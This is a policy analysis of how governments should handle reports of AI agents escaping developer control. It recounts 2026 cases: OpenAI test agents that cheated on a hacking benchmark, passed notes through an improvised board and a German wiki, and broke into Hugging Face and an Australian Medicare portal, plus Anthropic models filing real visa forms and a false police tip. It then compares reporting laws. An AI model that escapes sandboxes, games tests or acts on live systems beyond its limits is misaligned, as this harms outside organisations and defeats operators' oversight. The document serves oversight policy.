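# What governments should do with reports of AI agents escaping their developers' control

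## The incidents of 2026 and what a report is for

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools that let it act on its own towards a goal. It can run code, open web pages, fill in forms or send messages, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last one. During 2026, several of the companies that build the most capable agents disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers, or had acted on live government services, without being told to. Governments often learned of these events late. Incident reporting is the set of rules and channels through which companies tell governments about such events. Rules for reporting ordinary cyberattacks have existed for years, but rules for reporting incidents caused by the AI system itself are patchy. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no US federal law clearly requires companies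 to report such incidents.

### Sandboxes and control incidents

Companies train and test agents in sandboxes, which are closed test environments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. The model decides on an action, such as editing a presentation, and the sandbox carries it out while limiting what code can run and whether anything reaches the outside world. For some tasks, OpenAI also switches off internet access. But the isolation was not total, because agents sometimes need to install software packages and OpenAI left them a controlled way to fetch some.

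A control incident is an event in which an AI agent breaks the limits on it without direction from its operator or an attacker. The definition comes from voluntary guidance published in October 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their full term is "super intelligence control incident". US federal documents have used "super intelligence" for advanced AI since the autumn, and the phrase does not imply a system smarter than people.

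*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the definition of a control incident. The agent must take significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions must compromise the policies, controls or security measures that the operator put in place to limit the task or preserve human oversight. The definition does not require harm to outsiders, so an agent that breaks its limits but affects only its developer's own servers still counts. When an agent obeys instructions that an attacker hid in a web page (a "prompt injection"), the attacker is directing the agent, and the guidance does not treat such actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

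A cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, a computer system or its data, and a control incident by its source, an AI system. One event can therefore be both, as several of the 2026 cases were. The guidance also defines a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The cases that drew public attention were "escapes", meaning control incidents in which an agent acts on systems outside the environment it was supposed to stay in.

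### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Its case is the best documented of the year because both the victim and the agent's developer published accounts.

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer known as a flag. OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than it puts on its public products, to see the models' full ability. The tasks were very hard, and some may have had no solution. Before July, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model.

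OpenAI had set these agents up to work alone. Agents that got stuck began leaving messages for one another in a shared part of the company's infrastructure, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from the 198 unsolved ones. They found a way on to the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke into its systems over several days from 10 July. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's internal systems. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reported that METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, later found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly over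 six days. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents.

None of this raised the agents' scores. According to OpenAI, most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. Some had read online that the test also checked how an agent had found the flag, so they kept going to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's internal version of the test did not include.

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets the company hosts for the public. In late-July updates to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that four accounts on four other services had also been affected. Its August report added an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform.

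Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement, knowing by then that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not whose. OpenAI says that its security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, that its investigators made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, and that it went public on 21 July. According to Paganini (2026), which summarises Reuters reporting, OpenAI realised its own agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had published its notice. OpenAI said the Reuters reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them. In both accounts, the authorities knew of the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI later reported the case to the European Union's AI Office, which supervises the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU.

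OpenAI had earlier warning signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. Under the federal definition, this was arguably already a control incident, six weeks before anyone outside the company was harmed. In early July the agents caused an outage. The leaders who handled it did not know about the message board, and the tests resumed.

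### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In an internal test, OpenAI had the agent look for figures on Australian spending on medicines. The portal gives the public aggregate figures on the scheme.

OpenAI says it discovered the access on 11 August, 54 days after it happened. It notified the Australian government 30 days later, on 10 September, by writing to a general public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal (Stone, 2026, *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*). Stone finds this hard to excuse because OpenAI has about 75 staff in Australia, according to a commercial directory, and had retained a firm with four registered lobbyists. Australia's deputy prime minister had also met OpenAI's chief executive,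 Sam Altman, before the notice came, though he said he did not know what Altman knew at the time.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 24 September, two weeks after the email. According to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, the government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. Albanese also said it had written files to an internal server. OpenAI described narrower access, to aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), the claim about written files was still under forensic investigation that day. A week later, Stone wrote that the agent had gained the access needed to write files, which does not establish that it wrote any. There was less dispute about patients' information. SBS News' *OpenAI agent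 hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quoted Albanese as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

OpenAI's models accessed other Australian sites besides the portal. On 28 September the company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and wrote that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during training and evaluation in June. It named four agencies (Stanciuc, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, 2026). The company called the episode "a new kind of cyber incident". That description is fair but also convenient, because the difficulty of finding the right telephone number at Services Australia was not new.

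### Gemini and Anthropic's models

Google's case has the thinnest public record. Its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. It is unclear whether any government knew before then. Unlike the Medicare breach, this case also involved an outside laboratory, which could in principle have reported the incident too.

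In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing, PBS reported. Meta said that one of its models had hacked real systems before release.

In October Anthropic disclosed a different sort of event. It had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself told the government about the episode.

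The same disclosure covered a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia Police Department in July. Anthropic detected the incident in late September, and the department heard about it in early October. Police criticised what they called a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it.

Neither October case looks like hacking, because anyone can submit a form on a public website or send a tip to a police tip line. The limited damage came from officials receiving false information from a sender they had no reason to suspect. A security team watching for intruders would probably have seen nothing wrong, so these cases test the new definition better than the break-ins do. Hoefer thinks the visa applications fit it well, since the operator told the model to work in a practice environment and the model crossed into a live government process. The applications also drew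 a stronger response from Washington than the break-ins had. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported that they prompted the first action of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on advanced AI, which told companies to report such behaviour and remedy it immediately.

### Why the count is a minimum

Of the seven cases described above, two came from OpenAI, three from Anthropic, and one each from Google and Meta. An eighth involves OpenAI's agents and a German wiki. The count is rough because "case" has no precise definition. The attack on Hugging Face counts as one case even though it involved 700 agents, while 20 visa applications filed in two different months could count as one case or two.

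However the incidents are counted, the true number is almost certainly higher, because companhave found many of them by searching old records and have not finished searching. Stone reports that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' past internet activity and has found attempted intrusions at several other sites, including some US government sites. Altman has said that petabytes of logs remain to be reviewed, and one petabyte would fill roughly 4,000 typical iPhones. The Medicare breach went unnoticed for 54 days and the police tip for about two months, so events from the autumn may well be discovered in 2027.

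A company can also discover an event and not think it needs to be disclosed, as happened with the German wiki. OpenAI's agents made their first successful edit to the site on 24 May, and then used it as a message board for tips on cheating in their evaluations. In June a moderator noticed the traffic and began deleting it, and the agents put up backup pages. SiliconANGLE reported that on 21 June visitors from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco started browsing the site as a person would, and that the editing stopped the next day. This suggests, though it does not prove, that someone at the company knew by then. The public found out from a press report in September. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say what it had known or when. OpenAI explained that it had historically treated misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what people intended, as a matter for research papers.

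In its defence, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, including examples "that don't look like traditional security incidents", in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. That is true, but it is also the reason to distrust the count of reported incidents, because each company's total depends on what that company thinks is worth mentioning. A company that publishes many cases may simply be looking harder, or admitting more, than one that publishes few.

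Much is still unknown even about the public cases. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress again asked Anthropic whether anyone there, or at Irregular, an outside firm involved in the tests, had seen anomalous activity in the test environments before 23 July. Anthropic's first reply had not addressed that question. The office also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs, and whose job it was to read them.

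### What a report is for

Before governments respond to these cases by requiring every escape to be reported to a particular agency within a set number of hours, they should decide what the reports are for. In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) makes this argument about ordinary cyber incidents, for which governments have accumulated reporting rules over years. By the US government's own count, its agencies use 13 separate forms and 10 websites for incident reports, and only three of the 22 agencies with reporting requirements accept another agency's form. India requires reports within six hours. Healey argues that attempts to harmonise these rules will keep failing until governments work out why they want the reports. "What actions and decisions is such information supposed to drive?" he asks. The answer should determine both the deadline and the contents of the form.

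The argument does not depend on the attacker being human, so it also applies to control incidents. It may even be easier to apply there, because most of the rules do not exist yet and legislators can decide on a purpose before writing them. The 2026 cases suggest four purposes.

The most obvious use of a report is to warn the people affected. A warning is useful if its recipient can act on it. In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts. They could do both that afternoon without knowing who was behind the attack. Services Australia did not get a chance to act until September. The government can be the recipient of a warning, as it was in the Australian case, or it can pass the warning on when a developer does not know whom to contact.

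A report can also help stop an event that is still going on. Control incidents should be easier to stop than most cyberattacks because the agents come from a company that authorities can contact and that can switch them off. In July, this advantage went unused for several days. Hugging Face published its notice on the 16th. OpenAI's agents were meanwhile working their way through OpenAI's own networks, and the company began halting the test runs only on the 19th. An agency that had the victim's report and could reach every large developer might have connected the report to OpenAI's agents sooner. This is a guess, since Hugging Face could not say which model was involved and the agency would have had to ask each developer, though there would have been few to ask.

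Hoefer cares most about using reports to learn from failures. A single strange event is easy to dismiss, but a collection can show which controls fail repeatedly, which safeguards catch the failures, and which alarming events rarely lead to harm. He expects evaluators, standards bodies and insurers to use such a record, and he wants it to include near-misses because they show what nearly fails repeatedly. The published cases suggest one possible pattern, in which agents go outside their limits when they can't finish a job within them. The agents in ExploitGym were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and Anthropic's model had a practice form that would not load. Two cases from two companies are not much evidence, and each company sees mainly its own incidents. Somebody who received reports from all the companies could check whether the pattern holds.

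The last purpose is to hold someone responsible. Stone complains that the developer has almost all the evidence about what its agent did, while the affected organisation has to work it out. He asked how much staff time and outside help the Australian government had needed to deal with the Medicare breach, and nobody could tell him. Questions about who saw what and when, like those in the letter to Anthropic, also serve this purpose. They are reasonable, but they conflict with the aim of learning from incidents. Hoefer observes that a candid report, one that says which safeguards fell short and what the engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company that expects its report to be used in court will therefore put less in it.

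Cyber law has long separated some of these purposes. Miller (2021), in testimony to a US House committee, urged legislators not to confuse security incident reports, which give the government more visibility into attacks, with data breach notices, which deal with exposed personal information and are meant to protect privacy. DFRLab's *Who's Afraid of the SEC?* (2023) describes a similar distinction in American law: most state rules require notice to consumers so that they can protect themselves against identity theft, and most federal rules require notice to regulators so that they can manage risk.

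The Medicare breach shows how much a report meant to warn differs from one meant for learning. If OpenAI had set out on 11 August only to warn Services Australia, it could have sent the agency's security staff a single page that day with the name of the system, the date of the access, what the agent seemed to have touched and a person to ring. Gaps and mistakes would have been acceptable, because the agency could start checking its server while OpenAI filled the gaps. A report meant for learning would need the agent's task, its full record of actions, and an explanation of why the safeguards did not hold and why nobody noticed for 54 days. It would take weeks to write properly, and a wrong answer in it would do real harm. It would be useful mainly to a body that studies AI failures, and of little use to the people who run a statistics portal.

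OpenAI seems to have treated the two purposes as one. Fischer and Presta report that it has since admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. Separate purposes do not have to mean separate paperwork, which Healey's critics could fairly say is how the United States ended up with 13 forms. OpenAI had shown this itself in the Hugging Face case. It published preliminary findings on 21 July, the day after it made the connection, corrected and extended them a week later, and published the full technical report on 26 August. It discovered the Medicare breach during that process.

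## Who has to report, and under which rules

Eight documents deal with the reporting or control of AI incidents in the United States and the European Union. Four are law, and two of those take effect in January 2027.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Legal force | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | State law | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | State law | January 2027 |
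| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | State law | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | EU law | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with Article 55 | July 2025 |
| White House accord | Six companies | Voluntary | September 2026 |
| Super Intelligence Force statement | All AI companies | No stated legal basis | October 2026 |
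| Federal Key Practices | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Voluntary | October 2026 |

### The state laws

California's SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws already in force. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all far above that threshold. Even for a company just over it, the maximum penalty for one violation would be 0.2% of a year's revenue.

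New York's legislature passed a harsher bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in exchange for amendments that cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million and brought the law closer to California's. The RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both shorten the reporting window to 72 hours. According to Fischer and Presta, they otherwise use essentially California's definition of a reportable incident, and no escape so far has clearly met it. The state laws cover the companies involved in the known escapes, but probably would not have required them to report any of those escapes.

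### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers more models than California's law. It applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies that offer these models in the EU must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, wherever the companies are headquartered. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

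The European Commission's power to impose those fines began on 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The duty to report already applied when the attack happened. The AI Office judged OpenAI's report insufficient and opened an investigation. But Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. If OpenAI did not have to report, other developers may conclude that reporting voluntarily makes an investigation more likely. They could be wrong, because the attack was already public and the AI Office might have investigated anyway.

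The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has to show compliance some other way. According to a summary of the Code's commitment on serious incidents by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, signatories must watch outside sources such as press reports and incident databases, and must give customers, users and third parties a clear way to report incidents to them. A report to the authorities must cover the chain of events, the model's part in it, the harm and the root cause. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and the company must keep the records for at least five years.

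The same review shows that the companies had promised little on their own by late 2025, when the Institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The promises it did find depended on a model's capabilities. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the second of its safety levels. Google aimed to share information if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and posed an unmitigated risk to public safety. Neither commitment would have applied if a less dangerous model had got into somebody else's server. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Institute that it had set up a 24-hour protocol and points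 of contact with government agencies.

### The federal government's demand

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers each company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members that oversees the arrangement. The companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways, but none of the four layers commits them to tell the government when a model does so. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, although it acknowledges that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and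 said that AI firms should police themselves.

Ten days later, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force took a harder line in a statement to the whole industry. Its leaders said companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair the harm and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and added, "This notification and remediation process is not optional." Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) printed the full text in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and noted that it did not make clear how the government would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be.

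The task force did not cite a statute either. A federal body generally needs a power granted by Congress before it can impose a duty on a private company, and officials cannot create that power by calling something a "national security obligation". President Biden had set a precedent in 2023, when he used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to require developers to report on their largest training runs and their safety test results. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the October statement did not invoke the Act. It referred instead to the accord, which is voluntary and, according to Mascellino, has no reporting clause.

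The government could also act less directly, through the Federal Trade Commission, whose chair, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the task force's leaders. The commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so a developer that failed to report an incident might be at risk, but only if it had publicly promised to report incidents. The October statement is therefore a political demand with no publicly identified legal duty behind it. Companies that want federal contracts and goodwill may well comply. But a company that waited two months, as Google did before telling the public about Gemini, would be hard to punish for the delay alone.

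The task force's next steps support this reading. It held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, wrote that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, got the job of building a system for the companies to give early warning of breaches and other problems, so the demand for immediate reports had come before there was a system to receive them.

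By mid-November the administration had reversed course on its earlier threats, according to *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (金融界, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. An unnamed official described a White House meeting at which the task force urged agencies to go easier on companies that report major incidents and to cap regulatory penalties for the next 12 months or longer. In early December the White House published dates for the accord's commitments, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee review by the same date. None of the dates concern incident reports, and the pledges remain voluntary.

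### The Key Practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, is the most practical federal document, and it is also voluntary. It contains ten practices in five stages, from preparation to reporting. Much of it is about preventing or containing incidents. It advises operators to limit an agent's network access to approved destinations where they can, restrict communication between agents to intended channels, and build ways to shut an agent down quickly. OpenAI's agents in ExploitGym had got round limits of the first two kinds. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

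The agencies' voluntary practices are meant for a wider audience than the state laws. They address organisations that train *or evaluate* highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, and the agencies add that they may also apply to businesses that deploy such agents. This scope depends on what an organisation does with an agent, not on its revenue or the computing power used to create the model. Because the practices are voluntary, the agencies did not need to define their scope precisely. A legislator who borrowed the wording would have to say what counts as "highly capable" and how little supervision is "limited".

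### Evaluators, deployers and victims

The binding rules all apply first to the company that built the model, but in several of the 2026 cases someone else was also in a position to see the problem.

SB 53 puts no duty on an outside laboratory like the one that was testing Gemini, and the developer's 15 days to report begin only when the developer discovers the incident. An evaluator could notice a reportable event and tell the developer three weeks later without breaking any rule, and the developer would still have its full 15 days. The evaluator also has reasons to keep quiet, because the developer is its client and their contract may well restrict what it can disclose. This looks like the easiest gap in the current rules to close, because few laboratories run tests of this kind and those that do are likely to have logs and staff who can read them. A law could require an evaluator to tell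 the developer at once, and to tell the government if the developer does not.

Businesses that deploy agents are a harder case because there are so many of them. Suppose a shipping company uses an agent to compare fuel prices and the agent starts placing orders without permission. That could be a control incident under the federal definition, but the developer might never hear of it. The state laws impose no duties on the shipping company. The EU AI Act requires businesses that deploy "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, to report incidents, but a general-purpose purchasing agent usually wouldn't qualify. For now, the most likely way for a government to learn of such an event is for the business to complain to the developer and the developer to decide it matters enough to report.

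Victims are often the first to notice a break-in, as Hugging Face was. But they usually cannot tell whether it was a control incident, since the definition depends on whether anyone instructed the agent. Neither Hugging Face nor the Philadelphia police could have known that. Some victims do have to report intrusions under ordinary cyber rules, but a legal duty to report control incidents would require them to certify something that only the operator knows. It makes more sense to give them somewhere to report what they have seen. SB 53 requires California to set up a reporting mechanism for both developers and the public. The EU Code and the Key Practices instead call for developers to open their own channels for outsiders. Such a channel would have helped Hugging Face only if it had known which developer to contact.

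A cloud provider can see a burst of strange traffic leaving a customer's machines, but it ordinarily doesn't know what the customer told the agent to do. None of the eight documents gives cloud providers a reporting duty of their own. Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the largest cloud platforms, did not sign the accord. Requiring cloud providers to report suspicious agents would produce many false alarms and give them a reason to look more closely at customers' work, which customers would resist. Requiring them to preserve logs when a developer or an agency asks would be much less burdensome.

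The rules barely apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing what they do. A user who runs an agent on such a model at home has no duty to report under any of these rules. The Future of Life Institute lists Chinese rules from 2023 that require DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, all of which publish open-weight models, to report incidents to the authorities. But those rules deal with unlawful content and misuse by users, and a developer can report only the incidents it knows about.

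### Employees

A company's staff may know about an incident long before its leaders disclose it. If someone on the OpenAI team that saw the agents' message board in May had wanted to tell the government, the law would have offered limited help.

SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees from retaliation when they take concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. In May, an engineer who saw agents swapping notes about how to cheat on a test would have struggled to argue either. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates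 to anyone who uses it. These rules do not cover employees of outside evaluators, unless the evaluator is itself a frontier developer.

The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors as well as employees, so it suits outside testers better. But it covers only reports of breaches, so if the AI Act did not require OpenAI to disclose an attack like the one on Hugging Face, an employee who disclosed it might not be protected. In the US, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, which will lapse in early January 2027 if the current Congress does not pass it.

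Employee reporting channels deserve more attention because they are the only part of the system that does not rely on the company's judgement about what is worth reporting. If a channel had protected any employee who reported a control incident in good faith, whether or not the company had a duty to disclose it, the government might have heard about the German wiki in June.

### How many companies to bind

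*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) responds to the RAISE Act and argues that the rules cover too few organisations. Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, object that a threshold based on computing power is a poor way to assess agents. They would prefer criteria based on how autonomously a system works, where it operates and which tools it can use. They note that by early 2026 people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. Because developers cannot observe open-weight models in use, the two researchers want reporting to span the whole supply chain. They also warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators. If so, even an honest developer may reconstruct an incident wrongly, which is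 a good reason to want a second account from someone else.

A duty to report control incidents would not help with the example they find most worrying. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. This is alarming, but a person who released such a worm would be directing an attack, which is not a control incident under the federal definition. Even if the definition covered it, criminals would not report their own attacks.

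The argument for keeping the duties narrow starts with the fact that all the known cases in 2026 came from four companies, each large enough for SB 53's penalties to apply. An agency that deals with only a few developers can know whom to call at each one, and those developers are the ones who can switch the agents off. Extending the duties to other groups would bring more forms and more trivial reports. A small business whose agent misbehaved would also struggle to explain why.

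But that record is partly circular, because nobody has searched the shipping company's logs. Thresholds based on computing power will also become less useful if developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a related concern when he vetoed SB 53's predecessor in 2024. He said that focusing on only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, but a year later he signed SB 53, which has much the same focus.

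Separating the duty to report from the channel for reporting would resolve much of the disagreement. Matias and Zhang themselves ask for infrastructure that makes reporting less burdensome, partly because they think the RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid it. Governments could keep the duty, with its penalties, for large developers and the evaluators who test their models, and let deployers, victims, cloud providers and open-weight users report voluntarily through a simple form. The voluntary reports would be too patchy for an agency to estimate how often incidents happen, but it could use them to find out whether agents outside the four companies are misbehaving in the same ways. If they are, legislators could extend the duty.

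## Which events should trigger a report

California's SB 53 probably did not require any company to report the 2026 escapes, because they did not fit its trigger, the law's description of which events companies must report. Lawmakers can base a trigger on harm (someone got hurt), conduct (the agent crossed a limit) or capability (the event shows that a model can do something dangerous).

The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police shows how much the choice of trigger matters. No injury has been reported, so the tip would not meet a harm-based trigger. It would have met one if officers had believed it and injured an innocent man while arresting him, even though the model's behavior would have been the same. A conduct-based trigger would cover both cases, while a capability-based trigger would probably cover neither, because writing a plausible message to a tip line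 is not a dangerous skill.

Harm-based triggers are easy to apply. A company can usually find out whether someone is in hospital, and the agency receives few reports. But the reports come late, and whether one comes at all depends partly on luck. Conduct-based triggers produce earlier reports but also more argument about what the agent's limits were.

Capability-based triggers can prompt a report before anything goes wrong. Anthropic's and Google's promises to tell the government about dangerous models used this kind of trigger, as does part of the Frontier Model Forum agreement, which according to the Future of Life Institute covers "capabilities of concern" that could cause large-scale harm to society. But a hacking skill that alarmed people in 2025 may be ordinary by 2027, so somebody has to keep the list of reportable capabilities up to date. A developer can also discover a dangerous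 capability in a routine test in which the agent stays inside every limit. Capability therefore seems a better basis for a duty to share test results than for a duty to report incidents.

Before the 2026 cases, there was no settled answer to which events should trigger a report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 paper, noted that no consensus definition of an AI "incident" had emerged by July 2025. Its working definition of an incident was an event that caused real-world harm or could have.

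### The state laws

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. In the copy of the statute that Counsel Stack publishes, they are:

- Someone accesses, modifies or copies out a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm results "from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
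- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Under the item on weights, stealing the weights of even the world's most capable model would become a critical safety incident of this kind only once somebody got hurt. By then the thief might have had the model for a year, and a 15-day deadline would not help much.

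The item on catastrophic risk depends on another definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things in that incident:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
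- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

OpenAI's agents arguably did two of these when they attacked Hugging Face, since they carried out a cyberattack without oversight and evaded OpenAI's control, but the harm was not on the required scale. The most natural reading is that a risk of 50 deaths has "materialised" when about 50 people have died, though a lawyer could argue that a smaller harm also counts if it comes from the same sort of risk. California officials also took a narrow view. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

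Loss of control has the lowest threshold of the harm-based items, because it requires only one injury. The statute does not define "loss of control", but that may not matter much, because if an agent's unauthorised actions injured somebody, it would be hard to call that anything else.

Only the item on deception requires no harm, and it comes closest to covering the Hugging Face incident. Some of the agents kept hacking only to pass a check on how they had found the answer, which could be called deception. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception would not obviously apply, because ExploitGym was a test of hacking. But the agents seem to have been trying to satisfy the test's scoring rather than subvert OpenAI's monitoring, and the law gives no measure of "materially increased" risk. The developer also makes the first judgement, so there would probably be few such reports. An engineer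 would have to conclude that her employer's model had made a disaster with more than 50 casualties materially more likely, and then persuade the company to tell the state.

In November, LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general had sued OpenAI, saying that its lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face attack. Yet the state did not require a report of an attack it considered serious enough to take to court. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. That purpose is poorly served by a trigger that mostly depends on injuries, because it will generate evidence only about as often as injuries occur. The report also says that California will need to ensure that the government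 gets sufficient information on serious incidents.

The New York and Illinois laws will not fix this in January, because they use essentially the same definition, according to Fischer and Presta. New York nearly adopted a broader one. The bill that its legislature passed in 2025 covered a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, a critical failure of controls, and the theft or escape of a model's weights. Each counted only if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but no harm had to have occurred. Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this wording. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a very similar list, and its author, Scott Wiener, told Pho that Newsom should have gone with the original draft. Under the older wording, the Hugging Face incident would have been a much stronger candidate for a report, since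 hundreds of agents working together to break out is some evidence of increased risk. The visa forms would probably not have been covered.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has asked California to strengthen it by requiring developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for potential serious incidents (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposal defines these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. SB 53's four kinds of incident already apply whether or not the developer has released the model, so extending the law to models under test would add much less than dropping the requirement of injury. The proposal is still narrow, because it covers break-ins like those OpenAI made public in August but leaves out anything an agent does inside its developer's own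 network.

### The European Union's list of harms

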